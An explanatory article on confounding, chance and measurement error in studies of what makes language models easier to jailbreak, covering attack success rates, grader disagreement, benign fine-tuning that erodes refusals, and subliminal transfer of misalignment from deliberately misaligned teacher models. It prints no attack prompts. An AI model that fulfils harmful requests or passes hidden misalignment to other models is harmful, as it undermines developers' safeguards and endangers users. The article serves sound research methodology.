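# Confounding and spurious findings in studies of what makes language models unsafe

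## How studies connect a model's training to its safety failures

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their developers train them to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud, but some users look for ways around the refusal. Some models give in much more easily than others. A growing body of research tries to explain why by looking at the data, size and training method that developers chose. These studies typically conclude that some property X makes models less safe. That is a causal claim, and it can be false even when every number behind it is correct. X may have varied together with something else that made the models less safe, which statisticians call confounding. The result may also be spurious because of luck or faulty measurement.

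### Training, refusals and jailbreaks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes the stages in which developers build a model. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, which developers have first cleaned and often filtered for harmful material. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then turns the base model into something people can use. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't. Safety training uses the same methods, with examples in which someone asks for something harmful and the right response is to refuse.

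After a developer releases a model, a bank or hospital may fine-tune it again on its own data. This can weaken the model's refusals even when the data contains nothing harmful.

One complete training of a model is a training run. Runs involve randomness, and a random number called the seed fixes the initial values, the order of the data, or both. Two runs that differ only in the seed give two different models. To see how different, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned the same small Llama model five times on the same 14,624 question-and-answer pairs. In the most extreme case, after four passes through the data, one of the five models fulfilled 73% of a set of harmful requests and another 82%. (Some of that spread came from randomness in how the models generate answers.)

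A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give a harmful answer its developers trained it to refuse. A method for producing jailbreaks is an attack, and attacks come in several types: templates that people wrote by hand, rewordings by another language model, strings of characters that an algorithm searches for. The standard yardstick is the attack success rate, or ASR. Researchers take a list of harmful requests, run the attack on each, and pass the model's answers to a grader, which decides whether an answer counts as a success. The grader may be a person, a simple rule or, very often, another language model (many papers call it a "judge"). Then

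ASR = requests with an answer graded as harmful ÷ all requests.

The name "attack success rate" is slightly misleading. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rate counts the attacker's goals, not the individual attacks. An attack may get several tries at one request, and a single success is enough. If each try independently works with probability p, at least one of k tries works with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 10% chance per try becomes 41% with five tries.

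### From a dataset to a headline

Suppose a team suspects that long answers in training data make a model unsafe. Real teams have faced every decision this hypothetical team faces.

The team starts with one released model and six existing datasets, because collecting new ones is expensive. This first choice may matter most, since existing datasets differ in topic, size and tone as well as in answer length. The team then has to define "long", and it uses the average number of words per answer. The median, or the share of answers above some limit, could rank the datasets differently.

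The team then fine-tunes one copy of the model on each dataset. If every copy makes the same number of passes through its data, the copy with the largest dataset trains for the most steps, and Fraser and colleagues warn that nobody can then separate the effect of the content from the effect of the extra steps. The team could instead stop each run once the model's prediction error falls to a set level, but the copies may need different numbers of steps to reach it. The team must also decide how many seeds to run per dataset, and it has money for only one.

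The study then needs an attack suite, which consists of the attacks and the harmful requests. Public collections of requests are small. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) reports that the common ones hold 100 to 500 requests and that some papers have used as few as 40. Results also depend on details that papers rarely include in their main text. When Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one Llama model under several configurations that a careful researcher might have picked, the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 71% to 85%.

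Finally, a study's results can depend on its choice of grader. Beyer and colleagues also found that two widely used graders, compared on more than five million answers, diverged by up to 24% depending on the model. The choice can change which model looks worst. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compares seven models and reports that Llama-3.1-8B is the most vulnerable under a grader that applies fixed rules, while Mistral-7B is the most vulnerable under one that assesses the content of the answer.

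Having made all these choices, the team gets the following (invented) results.

| Fine-tuning dataset | Mean answer length, words | ASR | Rank by length | Rank by ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 40 | 22% | 1 | 2 |
| Law | 60 | 20% | 2 | 1 |
| Engineering | 90 | 24% | 3 | 4 |
| Cookery | 130 | 23% | 4 | 3 |
| Harmful answers, set A | 210 | 41% | 5 | 5 |
| Harmful answers, set B | 370 | 58% | 6 | 6 |

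The longer the answers, the higher the ASR, more or less. The headline writes itself: long answers in training data make models unsafe.

*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the examples in harmless datasets that degrade safety most tend to have longer responses. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) describes such examples as "characterized by long point-by-point responses" and hypothesizes that training on elaborate answers disturbs models' habit of usually refusing in a few words. Both papers propose filters that score each example by the activity it produces inside the model, rather than simply removing long answers. Long responses turned out to be a common feature of the examples these filters catch.

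Still, findings like these lead to data filters. Companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data need a rule for which data to accept, and Zhang and colleagues designed their filter for that setting. Developers use similar evidence to decide what to remove before pretraining, and buyers use it to choose between models. If the main finding is wrong, a hospital that cuts the answers in its fine-tuning data to a few words loses useful content without making its model safer, because whatever weakened the refusals stays in the data.

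### Three designs

The imaginary study correlates features of several fine-tuning datasets with attack success rate (ASR). The most similar real study is *Accidental Vulnerability* (Pandey, Simko and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned one Llama model on six datasets, two of them explicitly harmful, and measured thirteen features of each dataset, including length, toxicity and variety of vocabulary. The average ASR was 18.8% for the original model and between 20.0% and 61.7% for the fine-tuned ones. Studies of this kind start every copy from the same model, so differences in architecture or earlier training cannot explain the results. But they take the datasets as they are, with many features differing at once.

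Comparing released models takes even less compute, because nothing has to be trained. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) tested 59 small models from 15 model families (groups of models with a common architecture or other shared characteristics) against 12 attacks. They then checked whether ASR rose or fell with model size, amount of training text and general ability. This gives far more cases than six, and people really use these models. But two released models usually differ in nearly everything. Wang and colleagues write that their comparison between a Llama model and the Phi-3 series "should not be viewed as a controlled test of data quality", because the architecture and the alignment process differ as well.

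The remaining design changes one thing in the training data and holds the rest fixed. Fraser and colleagues tested whether the content of harmless fine-tuning data erodes safety or whether fine-tuning itself does. They kept the questions in two datasets and replaced the human-written answers with ones the Llama model had generated. Fine-tuning on the model's own answers did far less damage, which suggests that the content is responsible. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) applies the same logic to pretraining. It compares models pretrained on filtered data with baseline models, and finds that those trained on filtered data were the most resistant to attempts to undo the safeguard in all but one case.

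A controlled experiment can isolate a cause only if it changes one thing at a time. Replacing human answers with a model's own makes them more familiar to the model, but presumably also changes their length and style, so the swap narrows the possible causes without isolating one. Controlled experiments also take a lot of computing, especially in pretraining. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which each run of a 7-billion-parameter model, small by commercial standards, took about 15,000 hours of processor time.

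### Rank correlations, p-values and confidence intervals

To put a number on "more or less", the imaginary team computes a rank correlation. It replaces each length and each ASR by its place in the order, as in the last two columns of the table, and asks how well the two orders agree. The usual version, Spearman's, runs from +1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). When there are no ties, the formula is

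ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of cases and d the difference between a case's two ranks. Here four datasets are off by one place and two match, so Σd² is 4, and ρ = 1 − 24/210 = 0.89. Only the order matters. Had set B reached 99% instead of 58%, ρ would be the same.

The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a correlation of at least 0.89, in either direction, if length and ASR were unrelated. Six ASR ranks can be arranged in 720 ways, and 24 of these give a correlation that strong, so p = 24/720 = 0.033. The team calls the result statistically significant because p is below the conventional threshold of 0.05. Because the calculation assumes that length and ASR are unrelated, it can't give the probability that they are, so 0.033 doesn't mean there is a 3.3% chance that the headline is false.

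A high p-value does not show that there is no effect. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* tested whether size predicts robustness across seven models and found a rank correlation of −0.64 (p = 0.12). That correlation is fairly strong, but with only seven models it would have needed to reach about 0.79 in magnitude to be significant, so the sample is too small to settle the question. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of +0.11 between size and average attack success rate across 59 models, which is much better evidence that size matters little, at least among small models and on average over attacks.

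A confidence interval expresses uncertainty as a range. If 75 of 150 requests succeed, the ASR is 50%, and Beyer and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval from 41.7% to 58.3%. If the study were repeated 100 times, intervals calculated this way should contain the true value about 95 times. Each repetition would draw 150 new requests but test the same model, so the interval accounts for chance in the choice of requests but not in the training run.

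### Chance, mismeasurement and the wrong cause

A finding that is due to chance would disappear if someone repeated the study with new requests or new seeds. Chang and colleagues trained six models on each of 25 pretraining datasets and compared the datasets in pairs to see which produced more vulnerable models. In 23.4% of comparisons, using only one model per dataset reversed the order given by the six-model averages. Studying more cases solves this problem only if they are the right kind, since adding requests does not correct a result that came from an unusual seed.

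Repeating a measurement does not remove systematic error. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical clinical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Even with a hundred thousand patients, the comparison would be invalid because the two numbers estimate different things. In their terms, the estimate does not match the estimand, the quantity the study is meant to measure. Graders can also introduce systematic error into an attack success rate (ASR). The main grader that Chang and colleagues used put their models' average rate of failing to refuse at 0.528, but an audit of its labels lowered the figure to 0.278.

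An error of that size need not change how models rank if it affects them all equally, but it might well affect them unequally in the imaginary team's study of long answers. A model fine-tuned on long answers will tend to write long answers, and Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that measured ASR falls as a model's output gets longer, plausibly because the grader's error rate changes. That bias would hide the effect the imaginary team reported, while a grader that mistook length for compliance would make the effect appear even if it didn't exist.

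Finally, a real association can be attributed to the wrong cause. In the imaginary table, the two datasets full of harmful answers also have the longest answers. Without them, the ASRs of the other four lie between 20% and 24%, the correlation drops to 0.6, and p rises to 0.42. Four cases cannot show that length is harmless, but the harmful content now seems the more likely cause. The real study has the same pattern. Pandey and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.714 between answer length and ASR, and their two harmful datasets had the longest answers, averaging 123 and 374 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 56 in the general-purpose dataset.

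*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a study of how models retain their safety behaviour, reports a positive correlation between the length of a model's responses and how harmful a grader rated them. It notes that length was "not independently manipulated" and appropriately claims only an association. More seeds or a perfect grader would not show whether length itself causes the higher ratings. That would require varying the length while keeping the content the same.

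## Confounding: when several properties change together

### Observing a property and setting it

Answers to mathematics problems often come in numbered steps. Suppose that fine-tuning on mathematics weakens a model's refusals for reasons unrelated to the answers' format. Datasets full of numbered steps will then tend to produce less safe models, even if the numbering has no effect. The subject of the data is a confounder because it influences both the supposed cause (numbered steps) and the outcome (the attack success rate, or ASR).

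```
          subject of the data
            ↙             ↘
  numbered steps  ── ? ──→  ASR
```

Each arrow means "influences". A team studying numbering wants to know whether the arrow with the question mark exists, but the path through the subject produces a correlation either way.

In a hypothetical example, ten datasets contain mathematics and ten contain conversation. Models fine-tuned on mathematics have an attack success rate (ASR) of 50%, and models fine-tuned on conversation have an ASR of 10%, regardless of format.

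| Format | Mathematics | Conversation | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered steps | 8 datasets at 50% | 2 datasets at 10% | 42% |
| Plain prose | 2 datasets at 50% | 8 datasets at 10% | 18% |

The team observes a gap of 24 points. Suppose it then makes two versions of every dataset, one with numbered steps and one in prose, and fine-tunes on both. Each version averages 30%, so the gap disappears when the team sets the format itself instead of observing the format each dataset already had. Statisticians write P(Y | T) for the probability of outcome Y among cases where T happens to hold, and P(Y | do(T)) for its probability when someone makes T hold. Predicting the effect of changing T requires the second quantity.

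If rewriting is too expensive, the team can compare formats within each subject and weight the results by how common each subject is:

ASR if T is set = Σ (ASR with T within a subject × that subject's share of all datasets).

For numbered steps this gives 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%, and the result for prose is also 30%. The correction only covers confounders the team has thought of and measured. It also needs both formats in each subject, so it would fail if every mathematics dataset used numbered steps.

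### Mediators, selection, interactions and noise

A mediator is a step on the path from cause to outcome. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a Llama 3.1 model extra safety training, then fine-tuned it on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public set of about 52,000 everyday instructions with answers. The attack success rate (ASR) rose from 0% to 59.6%. Like most studies of benign fine-tuning, this one measured ASR using plain harmful requests without a jailbreak. When the team made every answer start with an apology, the ASR fell to 2.1% without retraining, so the model's opening words seem to mediate most of the damage. In a variant with less safety training, the apology only reduced the ASR from 85.7% to 34.9%, so fine-tuning may also cause damage through other paths.

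It is a mistake to control for a mediator as if it were a confounder. If fine-tuning makes models unsafe by changing how they open their answers, a team that compared only models with the same openings would find little effect and might call fine-tuning harmless, because the team had removed the effect it was trying to measure.

Selection effects come from the way cases get into a study. Suppose that half of 100 fine-tuned models are good at their task and half are safe, with no connection between the two, so there are 25 models of each combination. Developers publish the models that are good or safe and discard the 25 that are neither. Among the published models, all 25 that are bad at their task are safe, but only 25 of the 50 good ones are. Researchers who studied only the published models would wrongly conclude that being better at the task makes a model less safe.

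Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. For example, the effect of adding fine-tuning data can depend on the training method. Developers can fine-tune all of a model's weights, or they can use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes less computing power because it freezes those weights and trains a small set of added ones. Guo and colleagues tried both methods on the ordinary Llama 3.1 model. When they increased the number of Alpaca examples from 100 to 5,000, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 75.4% to 71.2% with full fine-tuning but rose from 2.4% to 44.8% with LoRA. The average of these two changes is an increase of about 19 points, which is not a good estimate of the effect under either method.

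Averaging over more runs reduces the effect of noise, which has no systematic direction, but it does not remove the effect of a confounder. For example, in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on 100 random problems from a school mathematics dataset. Over five runs, the attack success rate averaged 41%, with noise between runs giving a standard deviation of 17.5 percentage points.

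### Which harmless data does the damage?

The modern discussion of benign fine-tuning starts with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). After one pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general-purpose dataset, the share of harmful requests that Llama-2-7b-Chat fulfilled rose from 0.3% to 16.1%, and the share that GPT-3.5 Turbo fulfilled rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Fine-tuning on Dolly, another general-purpose dataset, raised both shares somewhat less.

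The team used the same system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message) before and after each fine-tuning, so a change of prompt can't explain the rise. Because the team controlled the fine-tuning, they can conclude that it weakened the safety of these models. But the experiment doesn't show which property of Alpaca was responsible, or whether almost any data would have done the same.

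Luxi He and colleagues scored harmless examples by how closely they resembled harmful ones inside the model, and found that many of the 100 highest-scoring examples were lists or mathematics. They then used keywords in the instructions to select random list and mathematics examples from Alpaca, and fine-tuned Llama 2 on each set.

| 100 examples used for fine-tuning | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| Random Alpaca examples | 13.0% |
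| Random Alpaca lists | 39.4% |
| Random Alpaca mathematics | 56.3% |
| Highest-scoring Alpaca examples (two scoring methods) | 66.5% and 71.0% |
| Openly harmful examples | 65.8% |

Lists and mathematics examples did more damage than random examples but less than the examples that the scores picked out, so something besides those two labels matters.

Comparing lists with random examples doesn't isolate the effect of format, because a request for "five ways to save money" also differs from other requests in topic and probably in length. He et al. also changed the format directly by rewriting the answers in randomly chosen examples as lists, which raised the attack success rate from 13.0% to 55.5%. This is good evidence that format, or something else the rewriting changed, has an effect. Surprisingly, the rewritten lists harmed safety more than Alpaca's natural lists did. Perhaps natural lists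 have other properties that protect the model, or perhaps the rewriting changed something besides the format.

Mathematics is not a single cause either. Within the school mathematics dataset, the 100 highest-scoring problems led to an ASR of 53.4%, while the 100 lowest-scoring problems led to an ASR of 19.4%.

In one of their results, a plausible cause failed to predict ASR as expected. They ranked Alpaca examples by gradient, the direction in which each example pushes the model's weights. The examples most similar to the harmful ones gave an ASR of 46.6%, lower than the 53.1% from the least similar. They suspected "other confounding factors". The ranking predicted ASR as expected only when it also included distance from safe refusals, with 66.5% for the top examples and 3.8% for the bottom.

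### Training settings that come with the data

When a team switches datasets, the training settings may change along with the content. The learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) doesn't affect whether a dataset contains lists. But if the team uses each dataset's recommended settings, the choice of dataset determines both, so the effects of the settings are confounded with those of the content.

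The learning rate is the best-documented case. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that higher rates generally did more harm on the same Alpaca data. In *Benign Samples Matter!*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that harmfulness rose and then leveled off as they raised the rate above 0.00005. This may partly explain why He and colleagues measured an ASR of 34.6% after one pass through Alpaca at a rate of 0.00005, while Qi's team measured 16.1% on the same Llama 2 model at 0.00002. The two teams also used different graders, and He's team had removed safety-related refusals from the data.

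The number of fine-tuning steps matters mostly at the start. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), fine-tuning on database queries raised Llama 2's attack success rate from 1.5% to 14.9% over more than 600 steps, but the rate had already reached 13.6% after ten. With dialogue summaries, it reached 22.1% after ten steps and 25.5% by the end. The first ten steps therefore accounted for 90% of the increase with the queries and 86% with the summaries. A difference between 400 and 600 steps may hardly matter, but a difference between three and ten could easily be mistaken for an effect of the datasets' content.

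The effect of batch size, the number of examples the model processes per step, is harder to interpret. He and colleagues found much less damage with batches of 50 than with batches of 10 or 20, and Guan and colleagues found that damage peaked between 10 and 20. But five passes over 100 examples take 50 steps with batches of 10 and only 10 steps with batches of 50. Unless researchers hold the number of steps fixed, a test of batch size also tests training length.

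System prompts can change how often a model gives harmful responses even before fine-tuning. In tests by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo's initial harmfulness rate ranged from 0% to 5.5%, a difference they attribute to the system prompts. A study that compares fine-tuning on Alpaca with fine-tuning on Dolly, using a different system prompt for each, should therefore compare each fine-tuned model with the original model under the same prompt, as they did.

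Novelty can also be a confounder. Fraser and colleagues substituted the model's own answers, and their results suggest that unfamiliar text does more damage. Datasets that differ in topic usually differ in familiarity too.

Guo and colleagues report that *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) argues that aggressive fine-tuning settings play a very large part in the loss of safety. Guo and colleagues' own comparison of full and low-rank updates supports this view, but it also changed the learning rate and batch size.

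### Alpaca and Llama 3: from 75% to almost nothing

Fine-tuning with full updates on 100 Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate (ASR) of Guo's Llama 3.1 model from 6.2% to 75.4%. Pandey and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the Alpaca set, their harmless baseline, and measured a rise of 1.6 points. An earlier study by He and colleagues fine-tuned the slightly older Llama 3 on 100 random Alpaca examples and got a result between these two.

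| | He and colleagues | Guo and colleagues, full updates | Guo and colleagues, LoRA | Pandey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Alpaca examples | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52,002 available |
| Updates | full | full | low-rank | low-rank |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.0002 | 0.00005 |
| Batch size | 20 | 20 | 32 | 2 |
| Training stops | after 5 passes | after 5 passes | after 5 passes | at a set prediction error |
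| Harmful requests | AdvBench | HEx-PHI | HEx-PHI | HarmBench |
| Grader | GPT-3.5, top score only | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini | HarmBench classifier |
| ASR afterwards, plain requests | 25.9% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 17.5% |

The use of jailbreaks does not explain the gap. Pandey's average change of 1.6 points covers three attacks, but the attack success rate on plain requests also barely changed, from 17.0% to 17.5%.

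The training method is a much better candidate explanation. Guo's two columns share the same model, data, requests and grader, but their results differ by 73 points. We can't attribute the whole gap to low-rank updating, because the learning rate and batch size also changed. The learning rate was four times higher in the low-rank runs. Evidence from full updates suggests this should have made things worse, so it probably didn't protect the model. The larger batch size may have helped.

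But low-rank updating can't be the whole explanation, since in Guo's experiments the ASR still reached 44.8% with 5,000 examples. Pandey's team had ten times as many examples available but stopped training once the prediction error fell to 1.3. Its measurements during training end at step 500, which is only about 1,000 examples at two per step. The team may therefore have fine-tuned on only a small part of Alpaca.

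He's column shows that training settings don't explain every difference. He's team and Guo's team used the same number of examples, learning rate, batch size and number of passes, both with full updates, yet their results were almost 50 points apart. The remaining possible explanations are the model version, the particular examples, the requests and the grader. He's team counted only answers with the top score of 5, and its grader marked down vague or repetitive ones, which presumably lowers the ASR. Pandey's grader could clearly detect a large rise, since it put the models fine-tuned on harmful data at 57% and 62% on plain requests.

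Under one training recipe, 100 harmless examples can destroy most of a Llama 3.1 model's refusals, but some other recipes do far less damage. Alpaca's effect on safety can only be stated for a particular recipe and way of measuring safety. We don't know how much each difference between the studies contributes to the gap in their results. The easiest next step would be for the teams to exchange their stored answers and run each other's graders on them, which requires no training. After that, someone would have to change the settings one at a time.

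### Who wrote the data

A careful team could find each of the rival causes discussed so far by checking the data or the training script. Subliminal learning is harder to detect. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original demonstration by Cloud and colleagues (2025), in which a model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misaligned models passed on their misalignment in the same way, through numbers and code.

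Askin and colleagues repeated this with more ordinary text. They trained a Llama 3.1 model to give bad answers on a narrow topic. This "teacher" then answered harmless questions, and another model filtered out any answer that looked misaligned. A copy of the original Llama, fine-tuned on the remaining answers, gave misaligned but coherent answers 57.6% of the time, compared with 6.7% before fine-tuning. The rate still reached 25.6% when the teacher solved mathematics problems instead, which leave little room for bad advice, so subtly bad advice that the filter missed probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

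Two datasets could match in topic, length, format and toxicity and still have different effects because different models wrote them. This matters for any study that measures datasets by their content. If the model that wrote a dataset also influences the measured features, as it surely does with length and style, then it is a confounder that researchers cannot adjust for using any measure of content.

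In normal fine-tuning, the text and its writer change together. Askin and colleagues separated them with distillation, in which a student model, here a Qwen model, learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each next word. The text can come from any source. They used two teachers, one misaligned on medical tutoring and one on summaries of sports texts, and had each teacher supervise the student on text from either model. The figures are the share of the student's answers that were misaligned but coherent.

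| Teacher | Text by the medical model | Text by the sports model |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 52.8% | 51.7% |
| Sports | 12.8% | 16.4% |

In this comparison, nearly all of the difference comes from the teacher, the model that supplies the probabilities. Changing the teacher moves the result by 35 to 40 points, while changing who wrote the text moves it by 1 to 4. The text still matters, since transfer was much weaker on mathematics than on general questions in other experiments in the paper.

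All of these teachers were deliberately misaligned. A well-behaved writer may have nothing harmful to pass on, so it is unclear how much the effect matters for ordinary datasets. Some evidence suggests that the writer matters even when it is well-behaved. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) used Alpaca data written by GPT-4 as a stand-in for a model's original alignment data. Fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers preserved the original alignment better than fine-tuning on an older OpenAI model's answers to the same questions. However, Chen's team measured prediction error on the alignment data, not harmful answers, and ordinary similarity of style could explain the result without any subliminal effect.

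A team can at least record which person or model wrote each dataset, and use the same writer for both datasets when comparing two. Otherwise, a difference attributed to "formal" versus "chatty" style may come from using different models to write the data.

### Is prediction enough?

Someone who runs a fine-tuning service might reply that confounding doesn't matter to them. They want to know which datasets will produce unsafe models, and a property can help predict that without causing it, just as a falling barometer helps predict storms without causing them.

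This is right for some uses. In the invented example at the start of this section, numbered steps have no effect on ASR, but datasets that contain them lead to an average ASR of 42%, and the others to 18%. If the service has money to test only half of its customers' models, it should first test the ones trained on datasets with numbered steps. It could also reject those datasets. That would lower the average ASR from 30% to 18%, but the service would turn away two harmless datasets and still admit two harmful ones.

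The predictor stops being useful when the service changes the data instead of sorting it. If the service rewrites the numbered steps as prose, the ASR stays at 42%. If customers learn of the rule and do the rewriting themselves, the predictor no longer works even for sorting, because the mathematics is then written as prose.

On the school mathematics dataset, training on the 100 lowest-scoring problems in He and colleagues' ranking gave an attack success rate of 19.4%, compared with 41.0% for random problems. The resulting model was almost as good at mathematics, with 19.2% of test questions correct against 21.0%. A practitioner could use the ranking to choose training data without knowing why it works.

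However, such scores can reflect answer length rather than risk. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that without normalisation, their gradient-based score tended to rank examples with short answers as riskier, although these examples did not always do more damage. A filter based on the raw score would therefore remove short answers unnecessarily. The researchers address this by rescaling each example's gradient to the same size, so that only its direction affects the score.

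A predictor can also fail in a new setting. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on the 100 Alpaca examples ranked as least dangerous by a gradient method modeled on that of He's team. The ASR was 52.7%, lower than the 76.2% for random examples but still far from safe. Guo's team takes this as evidence that dangerous outliers are not necessary for the collapse. By their description, however, their ranking used only similarity to harmful examples, the version that He's team had already found unreliable. Guo's team also tested the ranking by Guan and colleagues. In the model with the most safety training, the examples it ranked as least dangerous led to an ASR of 70.6%, compared with 63.4% for random ones.

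## How many independent models a study has

Even a team that has removed every confounder can mistake chance for an effect if it trains too few models. Suppose the team fine-tunes one model on each of two datasets, then tries ten attacks on each model with 400 requests per attack, and collects 8,000 graded answers. If the claim is about the training data, the team still has only one case per dataset, because a second model trained on the same data might have answered differently.

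### The unit of replication

The name for this mistake, pseudoreplication, comes from ecology. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, imagines a researcher who wants to know whether maple leaves rot faster at a depth of one metre than at ten. The researcher places eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth. A test on the sixteen bags can show that the two spots differ, but two spots at the same depth might differ just as much. Drawing a conclusion about depth from these bags is pseudoreplication. Hurlbert checked 176 field experiments and found this kind of error in 27% of them, and in 48% of those that used significance tests.

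Pseudoreplication here means counting repeated measurements of one trained model or dataset as if they were independent cases. In a jailbreak study, for example, testing one model on many requests gives repeated measurements of that model.

*What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) distinguishes what a claim is about, what receives the treatment independently, and what is measured, which researchers often confuse. In a study of training data, these are usually the dataset, the training run and the answer. The sample size is the number of units that receive the treatment independently, so collecting more answers from the same training runs does not increase it.

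Extra training runs don't always give a study more independent cases. Lazic and colleagues give the example of a claim that outbred mice are smarter than inbred ones. Testing it takes several strains of each kind, however many mice each strain supplies, because any two strains may differ for other reasons. Likewise, twenty runs on one dataset full of lists and twenty on one without would show that the two datasets have different effects, but not that lists are the reason. Pandey and colleagues used six datasets, so their correlations have only six independent cases.

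Studies can also mistake checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, for independent models. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) defines its unit of replication as "a training run from one initialization seed" and correctly treats the checkpoints of a run as repeated measurements of that run.

### 150 checkpoints from 30 runs

Fraser and colleagues studied how much chance affects safety results. They fine-tuned two models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two sets of everyday questions and answers, Dolly and an equally large part of Alpaca. They used five seeds for each combination and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, which makes 20 runs and 100 checkpoints. Ten more runs, on answers that the Llama model had written itself, bring the totals to 30 runs and 150 checkpoints. The team then tested the checkpoints,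 often several times, on 440 harmful requests, ten for each of 44 kinds of harm.

| What one could count | Number | Sample size for a claim about |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 440 | how a given model treats such requests |
| Checkpoints | 150 | nothing, since five come from each run |
| Training runs | 30, in groups of five | the effect of one dataset on one model |
| Sets of questions | 2 | datasets in general |
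| Base models | 2 | models in general |

Fine-tuning on the original answers raised harmfulness substantially for both models and both datasets, but the size of the rise was less certain. Scores varied most in the case described earlier, Llama after four passes through Dolly, where they ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. The team generated Llama's answers at a temperature of 0.7, which makes word choice partly random. At a temperature of zero, where the seed is the only source of variation, the five models still differed.

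The spread between models was wide enough to hide other effects. The fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at the higher temperature, but the ranges overlapped so much that a team with only one model could have concluded the opposite.

The ten runs on the model's own answers separate the effect of new content from that of the fine-tuning mechanics. Both kinds of run stored the model's weights at reduced precision, used low-rank updates and took more than a thousand training steps. Training on the model's own answers did far less damage than training on the original ones, whereas the damage should have been equal if these mechanics were the cause. When trained on its own answers to the Dolly questions, the model became slightly safer after one pass but ended up slightly less safe than it started. With five seeds on each side, chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference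 between the two kinds of run.

More seeds would not have shown whether the main result holds for other models. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on Alpaca five times, the resulting models were on average safer than the original. The researchers suspect that OpenAI adds safety measures during or after fine-tuning.

### How many runs does a five-point difference need?

The spread in the noisiest case gives a rough idea of how many runs a comparison needs. Five values drawn from a normal distribution span about 2.33 standard deviations on average, so a range of 0.09 suggests a standard deviation of about 0.04.

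Suppose a team wants to detect a true difference δ between two datasets. It wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the difference exists. With a standard deviation of σ between runs, the number of runs on each side of the comparison (each "arm") is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ².

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold of 0.05 and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a difference of five points, n = 2 × 7.84 × 0.04² ÷ 0.05², which is about 10 runs per arm. A t-test, which estimates σ from the same few runs, needs one or two more per arm. With five runs per arm, the team would have about a 40% chance of detecting the difference.

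The range of 0.09 is the widest in the study among dozens of combinations of model, dataset, checkpoint and temperature, so the typical spread is smaller. Halving σ cuts the required number of runs to about a quarter. Some of the spread also comes from sampling the answers. With 440 requests answered once each and a score near 0.775, sampling adds a standard deviation of at most √(0.775 × 0.225 ÷ 440), or 0.02. Removing that much leaves about 0.033 between runs, and the required number of runs falls to 7.

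The team could reduce the number of runs needed from ten to seven by having each model answer every request many times, but further testing could not reduce it below seven. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) gives a formula that shows why. If every run has its own test set, the variance of a method's average score is (σ² + v) ÷ n, where σ² is the variance between runs, v is the noise from the test items, and n is the number of runs. A larger test set reduces v but not σ².

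Other studies have found both similar and much larger spreads.

| Spread between models trained in the same way | Standard deviation, points | Runs per arm for a five-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| Fraser and colleagues, noisiest case | 4 | 10 |
| The same, without sampling noise | 3.3 | 7 |
| Chang and colleagues, new pretraining and safety training | 3.4 | 8 |
| He and colleagues, 100 random mathematics problems | 17.5 | 192 |

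Fine-tuning on 100 examples may be less stable than fine-tuning on 14,624. Whatever the reason, a team can't estimate the spread across its own models from a study that used a very different training setup.

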